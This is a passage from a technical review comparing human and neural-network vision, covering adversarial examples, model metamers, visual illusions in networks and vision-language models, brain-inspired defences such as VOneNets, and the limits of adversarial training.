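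Curvature also does not reliably predict how accuracy falls in practice. Under noise, systems with higher curvature lost accuracy more abruptly as the distortion grew. Under other distortions, such as filtering, the relationship reversed. The area under the curve was a better predictor, and systems with a larger area tended to lose accuracy more smoothly.

*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compares how often, and by how much, people and networks confuse two categories more in one direction than the other. If a network labels 20% of bears as dogs but only 6% of dogs as bears, the difference is 14 percentage points. People showed a difference in 71% of category pairs, averaging about 4 points, while networks showed one in 54% of pairs, averaging 14 points. People's errors were spread thinly across categories,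 but the networks' errors tended to concentrate in a few, which changed from one distortion to another.

Networks trained to resist distortions had one-way confusions as weak as people's or weaker, but these occurred in only 50 to 58% of pairs, fewer than in people. Newer designs, including those with the highest error consistency with people, still had fewer and stronger one-way confusions than people did.

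The finding about size is more secure because it held for every individual person, whereas the number of pairs depends partly on how many answers the researchers pool. There is less evidence that these confusions make a system decline abruptly. In the real data, most of this link disappeared once the team controlled for accuracy. In simulations with accuracy held equal, spreading one-way confusions widely increased the area under the curve, and concentrating them reduced it. The strong confusions are more directly useful for design, because each one is a specific failure mode that an engineer can look for and try to remove.

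### Rules for a fair test

Even a good statistic cannot correct for an unfair experiment. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) recommends that researchers isolate the property under study, match the test conditions, distinguish what is sufficient for a task from what is necessary, check that the result holds on other images, and avoid assuming from a machine's behaviour that it uses human methods.

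Fair comparisons also depend on how the images are chosen, as work with Shimon Ullman's cropped photographs showed. Networks' accuracy fell by an average of only 0.14 on crops that Ullman's team had chosen by testing people, but when Funke and her colleagues chose crops by testing a network, that network's accuracy fell by 0.99.

Designers can pursue the wrong mechanism if they assume that one sufficient for a task is also necessary. Small networks had struggled to judge whether two shapes were the same, and a version with an attention mechanism did better. Some researchers concluded that such tasks probably need feedback connections like those in the brain. Funke's team then trained a ResNet-50, which has no feedback connections, on 28,000 examples per task, and it reached high accuracy on every task. The network had already been trained on a large set of photographs, but people also bring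 years of visual experience to the test.

A study of closed shapes shows how easily a high score can mislead. Each image contained a large outline made of three to nine straight lines, either closed or with a gap, among shorter distracting lines. People picked out the closed outline 88% of the time, and a trained ResNet-50 was right on 99.95% of the images. People are thought to solve this task by following the line around, but the network's high score doesn't show that it learned to do the same.

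Funke and colleagues tested that assumption with 15 new versions of the images. The network still did well when the outlines were curved or had more sides, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or thickness. People still scored 91% when the lines were white instead of black.

The team then trained a different network that could use only small patches of the image, 33 pixels across, and so could not follow an outline. It still scored close to 90%. The distracting lines were all at least 32 pixels long, so a short line with a loose end usually meant that the outline had a gap. This flaw in the images made the task partly solvable without any notion of a closed shape.

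Even so, the ResNet-50 does not seem to have relied on this shortcut. When the team added distracting lines with short segments, the patch-based network failed but the ResNet-50 did not. The experiments ruled out one explanation of its success and made another unlikely, but they did not show how it solved the task.

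## Are people fooled by the same images as machines?

Error consistency compares people and networks on images that happen to be hard. Researchers can also show people adversarial examples, which are made to fool networks, and show networks optical illusions, which fool people. When the same image fools both, people and networks may depend on the same information or the same calculation. The overlap is real but small for adversarial examples. It is harder to measure for illusions, because many current models were trained on text about the famous ones.

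### How tiny changes add up

The simplest image classifier is linear. It multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products, and gives one answer if the total is positive and another if it is negative. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the total but may change each value by no more than a small amount ε. The best attack lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change then pushes the total the same way, and the whole shift is

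ε × m × n,

where n is the number of values and m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the shift grows with n even though no single value changes by more than ε.

A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high has about 150,000 values. If they run from 0 to 1, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record is about 0.004. If the classifier's weights have an average size of 0.01, changing every value by one step, in whichever direction lowers the total, reduces the total by 0.004 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 6. A total of +2 becomes −4, and on the usual conversion to probabilities, the classifier's confidence in the right answer falls from 88% to 2%.

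Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because most of the changes cancel out. If the weights are about the same size, the typical shift is 0.004 × 0.01 × √150,000, or about 0.015. A classifier can therefore handle noise well and still fail under a much fainter disturbance designed to fool it.

Goodfellow and his co-authors tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The attack changed each pixel by a quarter of the full range. People can easily see a change that large, but they can still read the digits without difficulty.

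Because a deep network has no single list of weights to attack, the team calculated the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the network's error. They then moved every pixel by ε in the direction that would increase the error. One deep network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The team concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

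That conclusion has not held up well. It assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region, where the network behaves linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the two lie in different regions, and that the network bends more often between them than it does in a random direction. The sum is exact for a linear classifier, but for a deep network it explains why a crude attack needs so little computation better than it explains why the network is vulnerable.

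### Signals that people ignore

The arithmetic also leaves out where the weights come from. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks learn them from real patterns in the data that people don't use. Let y be the correct label, written as +1 or −1, and let f(x) be some measurement of the image x. The measurement is useful if, on average over the data,

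y · f(x) > 0,

so that it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network has no reason to prefer a dog's ears to a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well.

To test this, the team altered photographs slightly so that a trained network gave a wrong answer, then relabelled each photograph with that answer. A picture that people would still see as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. Only the faint alterations connected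 the pictures to their new labels, so an alteration that produced the answer "cat" must have contained patterns also found in normal photographs of cats.

A second version of the experiment largely answers the objection that a little of the visible content might have leaked into the new labels. The team chose the wrong labels by a fixed rule, labeling all the dogs as cats, for example. Anything the network learned from the visible dogs would then lower its score on the normal test, yet it still scored 43.7%.

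The result also helps explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Networks trained on similar data probably learn the same fragile patterns.

Not every adversarial example works this way, as Ilyas and his co-authors acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls an example an "adversarial bug" if it exploits a blind spot in one particular set of weights instead of a pattern in the data. Combining several trained copies of a model might reduce these bugs, but not the patterns that the copies share. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that these fragile patterns are not always alien to people, because some are entangled with features that people can interpret.

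### Can people guess the machine's answer?

If adversarial images contain real traces of the wrong category, people might be able to find them. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to "think like a machine" and guess the label a network had given. In their first experiment, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each pattern, they chose between the network's label and one taken at random from the other patterns. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and they chose it more often than the random label for 45 of the 48 patterns.

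Seven more experiments made the task harder or changed the images. When people chose from all 48 labels at once, the network's label was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% by chance. The result was similar when people were asked what the picture was, with no mention of a machine. People also did better than chance on patterns that looked like television static, altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading surfaces.

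Many of the paper's most striking figures show how many people beat chance rather than how far they beat it. In the experiment with altered digits, for example, 89% of people beat chance, but each person's tendency to agree with the machine could still have been weak. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, cite a critique by Dujmović and colleagues, who argue that the agreement between people and machines is weak and depends on which images are chosen and how the experiment is designed.

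Succeeding at the task is also different from being fooled. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, but a classifier has to pick a label, and the label can't express that difference. Zhou and Firestone make this point, and they also doubt that people could succeed with the best-known kind of adversarial example, in which faint changes across a whole photograph of a panda lead a network to label it "gibbon".

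### Can faint changes sway people?

Veerabadran and colleagues tested those fainter changes. Their main experiments showed two nearly identical versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit. In one experiment, both pictures might show an omelette, one altered to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks participants chose the picture that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. The omelette itself couldn't help them answer. A general preference for the sharper or cleaner picture can't explain the result either, because the same pair appeared with both questions.

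About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments. They were slightly more likely than chance to choose the picture that the networks favoured. This effect grew with the size of the alteration and averaged roughly 3 to 7 percentage points across all sizes. The smallest alteration changed no colour value by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. With that alteration, people in the omelette-style experiment chose the favoured picture on 52% of trials, while a network that the team had not used to make the pictures chose it on 85.3%.

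People's choices were 2 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing, while the network's were about 35 points above it. Some participants probably weren't paying attention, which would reduce the measured effect, but even if half the answers had been pure guesses, the figure for the rest would be only 54%. When people had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made few mistakes even when the alteration was eight times as strong. The experiments show that people are sensitive to some of the same information, but not that they are fooled in the way the network is.

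To find out where the overlap comes from, the team also made one set of pictures with a convolutional network and another with a self-attention network, the design behind vision transformers, which resembles the visual system less. When people were asked which of two pictures looked more like the target, they chose the self-attention network's picture about 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. That network's alterations tended to follow the edges of objects. This suggests that the overlap comes from statistical regularities in photographs, which any good learner may pick up. Engineers therefore have little reason to expect that copying the brain's layout alone would make a network fail as people do.

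### Different to people, identical to a network

Adversarial examples reveal changes that affect a network but hardly affect people. Metamers can reveal differences that people see but that have little or no effect on a network. The term comes from the study of colour, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same because they stimulate the eye equally. Networks have metamers too. For example, a unit that only adds two numbers gives 4 for both (3, 1) and (0, 4), and nothing later in the network can recover the difference.

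In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated metamers for ten networks trained to recognise objects. To make each one, they recorded the activity that a photograph produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity. People asked to sort the metamers into 16 categories did well with those from early stages but were close to guessing with those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The networks recognised these late-stage metamers as easily as the original photographs. The team found the same pattern in networks that recognise spoken words.

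This mismatch differs from the ones that engineers already try to fix. Training networks to rely less on texture and more on shape did not make their metamers more recognisable. Training on adversarial examples reduced the mismatch but did not eliminate it. Among 25 networks trained this way, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31, and a sample of 25 is too small to rule out a moderate link).

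Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, and the task doesn't require the network to ignore it.

A camera is unlikely to capture a metamer by accident, so metamers are weak evidence about everyday accuracy. They matter more for monitoring. If an engineer added an alarm for unusual activity in a network's late stages, a metamer would not trigger it, because it produces the same activity there as an ordinary photograph. An alarm that also checked the image itself would be more likely to detect the metamer.

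### When networks respond to illusions

Researchers have also shown networks images that fool people. The rotating snakes illusion is a still picture of coloured rings that seem to turn. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) showed it to PredNet, a network trained to predict the next frame of a video. PredNet should have predicted the same still picture again, but its predictions contained rotation. Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022) followed up with 1,500 images in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, and found that the network's responses clearly separated motion illusions from other pictures.

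PredNet is based on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from the errors. The result fits the theory, but the illusion can also arise without prediction. *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity* (Bach and Atala-Gérard, 2020) reproduces the illusion with an array of simple motion detectors whose outputs level off when the signal is strong. The model has no adjustable settings, and it also predicts that the illusion reverses for certain shades of grey, as it does for people.

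Motion detectors of this type are central to the clearest link so far between an illusion and an adversarial example. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulation of the fruit fly's visual system built from a map of the real connections between the fly's neurons. A small network added to the simulation used its output to judge whether an approaching object would hit the fly.

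The detectors compare neighbouring points at slightly different times. Let Cᵢ be the brightness at an inner point, relative to the average, and Cⱼ the brightness at a point further out. The detector's output is the average of

Cᵢ(earlier) × Cⱼ(now) − Cⱼ(earlier) × Cᵢ(now).

When a bright spot moves outwards, as it does on an approaching object, the first product is (+1) × (+1) = +1 and the second is 0. A positive result means expansion. If the spot turns dark as it moves, the first product becomes (+1) × (−1) = −1, which means contraction, although the spot has still moved outwards. This is the reverse-phi illusion, in which people see motion backwards when contrast flips between frames, and flies turn the wrong way.

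Reverse-phi made the simulated fly miss collisions, as expected. The team then used a standard adversarial method to design a surface pattern for the object with the same effect. This pattern also pushed the detector formula towards negative values, close to those that reverse-phi produces. To check that this was the cause, they designed more patterns using only the formula, not the simulation. Patterns that lowered the formula's value cut the estimated probability of a hit to about 0.3, while patterns that raised the value left the probability above 0.8.

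The team also ruled out the explanation that the adversarial pattern was merely unfamiliar. They found other patterns that were just as far from anything in the training data but restored the right answer.

This is stronger evidence than a shared wrong answer, because it identifies the calculation that fails in both cases. But it comes from one trained version of one simulation, and nobody has yet shown the adversarial patterns to a living fly. Similar networks without the fly's detailed connections also resisted almost every disturbance better, so the fly's wiring did not protect the simulation in general.

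### Seeing an illusion or remembering one

Unlike the fly simulation, VLMs are trained on data that includes famous illusions and their explanations. A VLM may therefore say that two equal lines with arrowheads are the same length because it has compared them or because it recognises the figure.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, separated the two by altering 27 classic illusions so that the textbook answer became wrong, for instance by making two supposedly equal circles really different in size. They also made control versions of every picture without the parts that cause the illusion. A model scored only if it answered both a question and its opposite correctly. The 15 models they tested date mostly from 2025. These are three of the results:

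| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Control, original | Control, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-5 averaged 48% on the illusions because it got nearly all the originals right and nearly all the altered versions wrong, as a model that always gave the textbook answer would. Poor vision explains part of this drop, since GPT-5's accuracy also fell when the controls were altered, by 44 points compared with 87 for the illusions. Claude Opus 4.1 lost about 40 points on each, so the illusions' familiarity added almost nothing to its drop. The smallest Qwen model did badly on altered pictures of both kinds, which suggests weak vision.

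Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its score on altered size illusions by 64 points but lowered its score on the originals by 84. Sun and colleagues interpret the gain as a sign that the model can detect the difference when memory doesn't interfere. A simpler possibility is that the instruction changed its default answer from "same" to "different".

In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave Google's Gemini Flash models tools for drawing on the pictures they were shown. The models usually placed a straight reference line in the right position beside the line they were judging. They then often reported that the judged line was straight, even when it visibly curved away from the reference. Wang and Wang suspect that the models had rarely met pictures that resemble an illusion but aren't one. This is plausible, but they couldn't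 test it because the competition they entered didn't allow training.

The best evidence on current models comes from *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026), by the lead researcher of the PredNet study. He drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions, including versions with the misleading parts reversed or removed. He asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 eight kinds of question about the pictures, with extended reasoning on and off, and collected 460,800 answers. Some questions asked what was physically true and others asked how the picture looked. They also varied in the information they supplied, from a false hint to the correct answer.

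When asked for the physical fact, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time, and Haiku gave it 3% or 13% of the time, depending on the setting. When asked how the picture looked, the models gave the illusory answer in 71 to 89% of cases, even after being told the truth. The models might have just favoured one side of the picture, so Watanabe checked whether their answers switched sides when the misleading parts did. With reasoning on, 85% of Sonnet's answers that named a side followed the illusion. Haiku without reasoning was near chance. For 16 of the 25 illusions, Sonnet's answers depended on what was in the picture and not just on recognising the figure.

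Both models reported a triangle in a version of the Kanizsa figure where people see none, and movement in versions of two motion illusions that look still to people. Results for the rotating snakes illusion were mixed. Sonnet claimed that even the still version rotated, which suggests it was relying on memory. But with reasoning on, it also named the expected direction of rotation in 99% of cases for the real illusion, and that direction depends on the order of light and dark in the picture.

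Even an answer that follows the picture may not reflect an illusion in the human sense, because a model could have learned the general rule that lines with outward-pointing fins look longer and applied it to any new drawing. Watanabe accepts that his data can't rule this out. In the test of physical facts, the true answer for illusions with two things to compare was always "the same", and real differences of 10% appeared only in pictures without the misleading parts, so a model that had memorised "it's an illusion, so they are equal" would have done just as well.

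A better test would combine the two studies by putting small real differences in length inside new illusions and asking about the actual lengths. If a model misperceives length, its errors should grow as the misleading parts get stronger, and a real difference of a particular size should cancel the illusion. If it is reciting a memorized answer, it should keep answering "the same" until the real difference is large, whichever line the misleading parts make look longer.

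### What a designer can do with the difference

The remedy depends on the cause. For a model that recites, Sun and colleagues suggest training on pairs of pictures in which a small visual change reverses the right answer. That training would probably do little for a model that can't see the change, because such a model needs better vision. An engineer can use the controls to decide which remedy to try.

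When people and machines fail for the same reason, as with the fly's motion detectors, copying the biology also copies the fault. A drone that uses such detectors to avoid collisions would need a second cue, such as the growth of the object's outline, and its designers should check that no single surface pattern can defeat both. When only the machine fails, human performance shows that the task can be done without the weakness. But people are unlikely to notice the failure, because an altered photograph looks normal to them and gives them no reason to check the machine's answer.

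Some human illusions may be useful. In *Illusions in Humans and AI*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) give the example of Mach bands, which exaggerate the contrast where light and dark areas meet and help radiologists notice faint boundaries in scans. They suggest that AI systems might benefit from something similar. Unlike a radiologist's eyes, however, a machine can sharpen the edges in one copy of a scan and take its measurements from the original.

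## Do models built or trained to resemble the brain resist disturbance better?

Most of the alterations that fool neural networks hardly affect people, so researchers have tried to make networks more robust by copying parts of the visual system. Some build a simulation of part of that system into the network. Others train an ordinary network to respond as recorded neurons do. Both methods usually produce networks that are more robust than those with no defence, but the more important comparison is with adversarial training, which doesn't rely on biology.

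### A simulated visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, handles an early stage of vision, and many of its neurons respond to edges and stripes at particular angles. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues compared 30 networks and found that those whose activity better predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 also tended to hold up better under weak adversarial attacks (a correlation of 0.85). They then built a V1-like stage, the VOneBlock, and replaced a network's first layers with it to make a VOneNet.

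An image goes through the block in three steps:

1. A bank of 512 filters measures how strongly each small region contains stripes of a given angle and width. The team drew the filters' settings at random from published measurements of V1 neurons, and training never changes them.
2. Half of the channels act as "simple cells", which pass on positive responses and set negative ones to zero. The other half act as "complex cells", which combine two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, so they respond to a stripe wherever it falls within the region.
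3. The block adds random noise to each response, with a variance equal to the size of the response. Real neurons vary in roughly this way when an animal sees the same picture twice.

The rest of the network then trains on ImageNet as usual. These are the results for ResNet-50, in % correct:

| Model | Clean images | Under attack | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
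| With the VOneBlock | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
| With adversarial training | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |

The VOneNet almost matched adversarial training under attack and lost much less accuracy on clean images. But the attacks were weak. Those that capped the change to each colour value allowed at most one step on the 0 to 255 scale, while adversarial training had used changes of up to four steps. The VOneNet's gain on corrupted images was also small, and another network, trained with added noise and restyled pictures, reached 52.6% accuracy on them.

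Most of the protection depends on the noise. Without it, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, which left the VOneNet only about four points above the ordinary network. The filters also matter, since adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of the overall improvement. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) suggests that noise protects the network by spreading out its responses until those to a clean image overlap with those to its altered version. The study also found that noise has competing effects, which create a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean images.

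Matching biology exactly seems to matter less. When Dapello and his co-authors drew the filter settings evenly from the biological range instead of copying their real distribution, accuracy under attack didn't measurably change, and accuracy on corrupted images fell by 1.1 points. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) repeated the comparison on smaller images and found a relative drop of 8.72% in accuracy on corrupted images.

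### Training a network to match recorded neurons

The other method keeps the network's design and changes its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019) introduced a version based on mouse V1. Researchers show an animal many pictures and record how its neurons respond. If rᵢ and rⱼ are the lists of responses to pictures i and j, their similarity is

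Sᵢⱼ = (rᵢ · rⱼ) / (|rᵢ| |rⱼ|),

which is 1 when the two pictures produce the same pattern of activity and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. The program calculates the same quantity from the network's own activity. In outline, the loss is then

L = L(task) + λ × average over pairs of (Sᵢⱼ(network) − Sᵢⱼ(brain))²,

where L(task) measures the network's labelling mistakes and λ sets how much the match to the brain counts. If two pictures have a similarity of 0.8 in the mouse and 0.3 in the network, that pair contributes 0.25 to the average. Published versions measure the mismatch in different ways, but none of this kind needs to pair each unit in the network with a particular neuron.

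Mineault and colleagues collected the main results, with gains in percentage points over the same network without the brain data:

| Recorded neurons | Use | Disturbance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1, about 8,000 | Similarity loss | Random noise, standard deviation 0.08 | 22.5 and 12.9 (two image sets) |
| Macaque inferior temporal cortex, 188 | Similarity loss | Attacks changing each value by up to 0.001 or 0.002 | 20.9 and 11.1 |
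| The same 188 | Similarity loss | Attacks with a total size of 0.25 or 0.2 | 13.3 and 9.6 |
| Macaque V1, 102 | VOneBlock | The stronger VOneNet attacks | 37.1, 36.4 and 18.1 (three networks) |
| Macaque V1, 458 | Network also predicts the neurons' responses | Distorted images | 9.0 |

The inferior temporal cortex is a late stage of object recognition. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The VOneNet row needs a correction because the 102 neurons were used to check how well the block matched V1, not to set its filters. The gains can't be ranked because the networks, images and disturbances all differ.

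### A robust teacher in place of the brain

It isn't obvious why matching a brain's responses to normal pictures should help with altered ones. Mineault and his co-authors tested the idea using a small network as a stand-in for the brain, because they could record its activity completely. They made this network robust through adversarial training, then used it as a teacher for student networks that learned to classify short artificial signals representing digits. Some students learned only from the teacher's labels, while others also matched the similarities in the activity of the teacher's three inner layers, using only clean examples.

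With the smallest training set, students with no aid scored 45% under attack. Students with matched activity scored 62%, so a network's responses to clean examples contain usable information about how to resist attacks. Students that were adversarially trained scored 68%. Combining the two methods added at most about one point to adversarial training alone. The team estimates that doubling the computing power could produce the same gain.

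The team then repeated the test on CIFAR-10 photographs and added noise to the teacher's activity, as real recordings would have. The benefit shrank and eventually disappeared.

The similarity formula shows why noise does this. Suppose each recorded response is a true signal plus independent noise of the same average size as the signal. The noise tends to cancel in the numerator, but it increases the magnitude of both lists of responses and so doubles the denominator. True similarities of 0.4 and 0.3 shrink to 0.20 and 0.15. Because the cancellation is imperfect, each similarity would also typically be off by about 0.06 with 188 neurons, more than the 0.05 gap that the network is supposed to learn. With 8,000 neurons, the typical error would be about 0.01.

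The network therefore learns to copy random noise in the recording. The noise in a VOneNet doesn't cause this problem, because it changes every time and the later layers learn to ignore it. Researchers can reduce the problem by showing each picture many times or, as the mouse study did, by fitting a model that predicts each neuron's response and using its predictions as the target.

### The missing comparison

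Mineault and his co-authors point out that most of these studies compare brain-inspired networks with undefended ones. That comparison can show that brain data help, but an engineer choosing a defence needs to know whether they help more than adversarial training does.

Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise

the average over training images of max L(x + δ, y), with no value of δ larger than ε,

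where x is an image, y its label and δ the alteration. In practice, a program alters each training image in around ten small steps, each of which increases the network's error, and then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the result correctly. This makes training several times more expensive.

Adversarial training has usually improved robustness more than making models resemble the brain, in studies that compared the two. In the 2019 mouse study, an adversarially trained network scored 0.029 on a measure of robustness, against 0.0034 for the network trained on mouse data. The study notes that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and prepares a network specifically for the type of attack used in training.

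A comparison should also check whether the brain data matter. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) found that the mouse similarities correlated at 0.83 with similarities calculated from the pictures' pixels. It kept the form of the loss and replaced the mouse data with a simplified version of the pixel similarities. If this substitute works about as well, as the paper proposes, the mouse data supplied information that was already in the pictures. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) reports such gains from using recordings of electrical activity from the human scalp.

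The choice of baseline matters for bad weather as well as for attacks. *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations* (Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter based on the retina, where many cells respond to contrast rather than brightness. The filter subtracts blurred copies of an image from the original, leaving mostly edges, and can set the weakest 70% of values to zero with little loss of accuracy. The team trained five networks to label every pixel of clear street scenes, then tested them on scenes in adverse conditions. They scored each network by the overlap between the predicted and true regions.

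The best version of the filter raised the average scores of three networks, one of them from 23.6 to 34.6. It lowered the scores of the other two, including the strongest, which fell from 72.0 to 68.4. The team calls the improvement consistent, but these figures don't support that for bad weather in general. Even with the filter, the weakest networks scored less than half what the strongest scored without it, so a designer would gain far more by choosing a better network. The sparse images may still be worthwhile for a camera that has to save power or bandwidth.

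### When a defence only hides the weakness

Attackers usually find a network's weak points by following its gradient. If the network adds random noise, the gradient changes each time they calculate it, and the attack may miss those weak points. The network then looks robust even though a better attack would succeed.

Dapello and colleagues checked whether the VOneNet resisted attacks only because its noise disrupted them. At every step of an attack, they averaged ten gradients, which cuts the random error by a factor of about three. They also confirmed that stronger attacks did more damage and could bring accuracy down to zero. When they switched the noise off during both the attack and the test, the VOneNet kept more than half of its gain in robustness, so at least that part can't come from noise disrupting the attack.

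Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) suggest in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* that earlier tests may have overestimated how robust VOneNets are. They tried to test seven of these networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but had to leave them out because the attacks wouldn't run on them. A test that fails to run isn't evidence either way, though, and the original team had adapted its attack to the noise. The gain against weak attacks is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and it tells us little about stronger attacks.

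There is more reason to doubt a recent model of the retina. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated the electrical connections between neighbouring light-sensitive cells, known as gap junctions. The current from cell j into cell i is

Iᵢⱼ = g × (Vⱼ − Vᵢ),

where V is a cell's voltage and g the strength of the connection. Current flows from the higher voltage to the lower one, which smooths out small differences between neighbouring pixels. The simulation runs for 300 milliseconds per image and passes each cell's peak voltage to an ordinary network.

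Under a strong multi-step attack, three networks with this filter scored 44 to 68%, compared with about 10% for simple defences such as image compression. After the team added random black and white specks to the training images, two of the three scored 83% and 85%, but those two scored only 76% and 79% under a weaker single-step attack. A multi-step attack should do at least as much damage as a single-step one, so this reversal suggests that the stronger attack wasn't working properly.

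The team also found that the advantage disappeared when it let gradients pass through the filter during training. Yue and his co-authors connect this with the lack of feedback from the cortex to the retina. A simpler explanation is that the filter mainly hides the gradient from the attacker. Attacking the original networks through the version of the filter that lets gradients pass would help show which explanation is right.

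### Are the neurons themselves robust?

Copying neurons makes sense as a defence only if the neurons, or the way they work together, are robust. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested this by attacking neurons in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex. An attacker can't read the gradient of a brain, so the team fitted a network to predict the responses at 21 recording sites and used it to design altered pictures. They showed these to the monkey, refitted the network to the new responses, and repeated the process over six days. They measured each site's sensitivity as

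(largest change in response that a permitted alteration caused) / (normal spread of responses across pictures).

Sites in the monkey's brain were about ten times less sensitive to altered pictures than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The gap with the adversarially trained networks may be larger, since a better model of the monkey's brain might have led to stronger attacks on the sites. People couldn't reliably detect the smallest alterations, scoring 51% when guessing would give 50%. With somewhat larger alterations, pictures that normally drew little response from a site drew as strong a response as the kind of object it normally responded to most.

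The team measured individual sites, not what the monkey perceived, so the monkey may still have seen the pictures correctly. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct such errors by pooling signals from many neurons or by processing them further at a later stage. If the correction happens at a later stage, even a perfect copy of the inferior temporal cortex would lack it.

Across many models, resemblance to the brain is also only modestly related to robustness. Hoak and her co-authors tested 118 networks on 106 benchmarks that measured similarity to brains, similarity to human behaviour, and performance on related tasks. Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Similarity to human behaviour explained about 7%, and only under the weakest attack. Some individual benchmarks explained much more, including responses to textures in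 V1, which partly supports the finding that led to VOneNets.

That correlation doesn't show that resemblance causes robustness. In Dapello's data, adversarially trained networks predicted V1 better than any ordinary network did, so training for robustness may produce the resemblance. VOneNets with and without noise also matched V1 about equally well but differed greatly in how well they withstood attack.

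### Where the best defences stand

The strongest results still come from adversarial training on a large scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted their loss with a formula that, for perfect training images, reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

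Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The best network in the study scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 when attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 steps. The formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, and that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips available at the time.

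To find out why accuracy would level off, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would get all the other pictures right, their average score on the whole test would be 90.46%. The attack had changed some pictures so much that they no longer clearly showed the original object. Without the 727 pictures the team judged invalid, the network scored 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%. The human figures are rough, but they imply that the usual test exaggerates how much networks can still improve. The figures may also overstate human accuracy, because the attacks targeted the network, not human vision.

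*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 defended models published up to 2024. The most robust one scored 75.28% on the same CIFAR-10 test. On clean images it scored 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. On ImageNet, defended models scored an average of 8.5 points lower on clean images than undefended models of the same design. One of the strongest ImageNet defences scored 62.3% against changes of up to 4 steps, four times the limit in the VOneNet tests.

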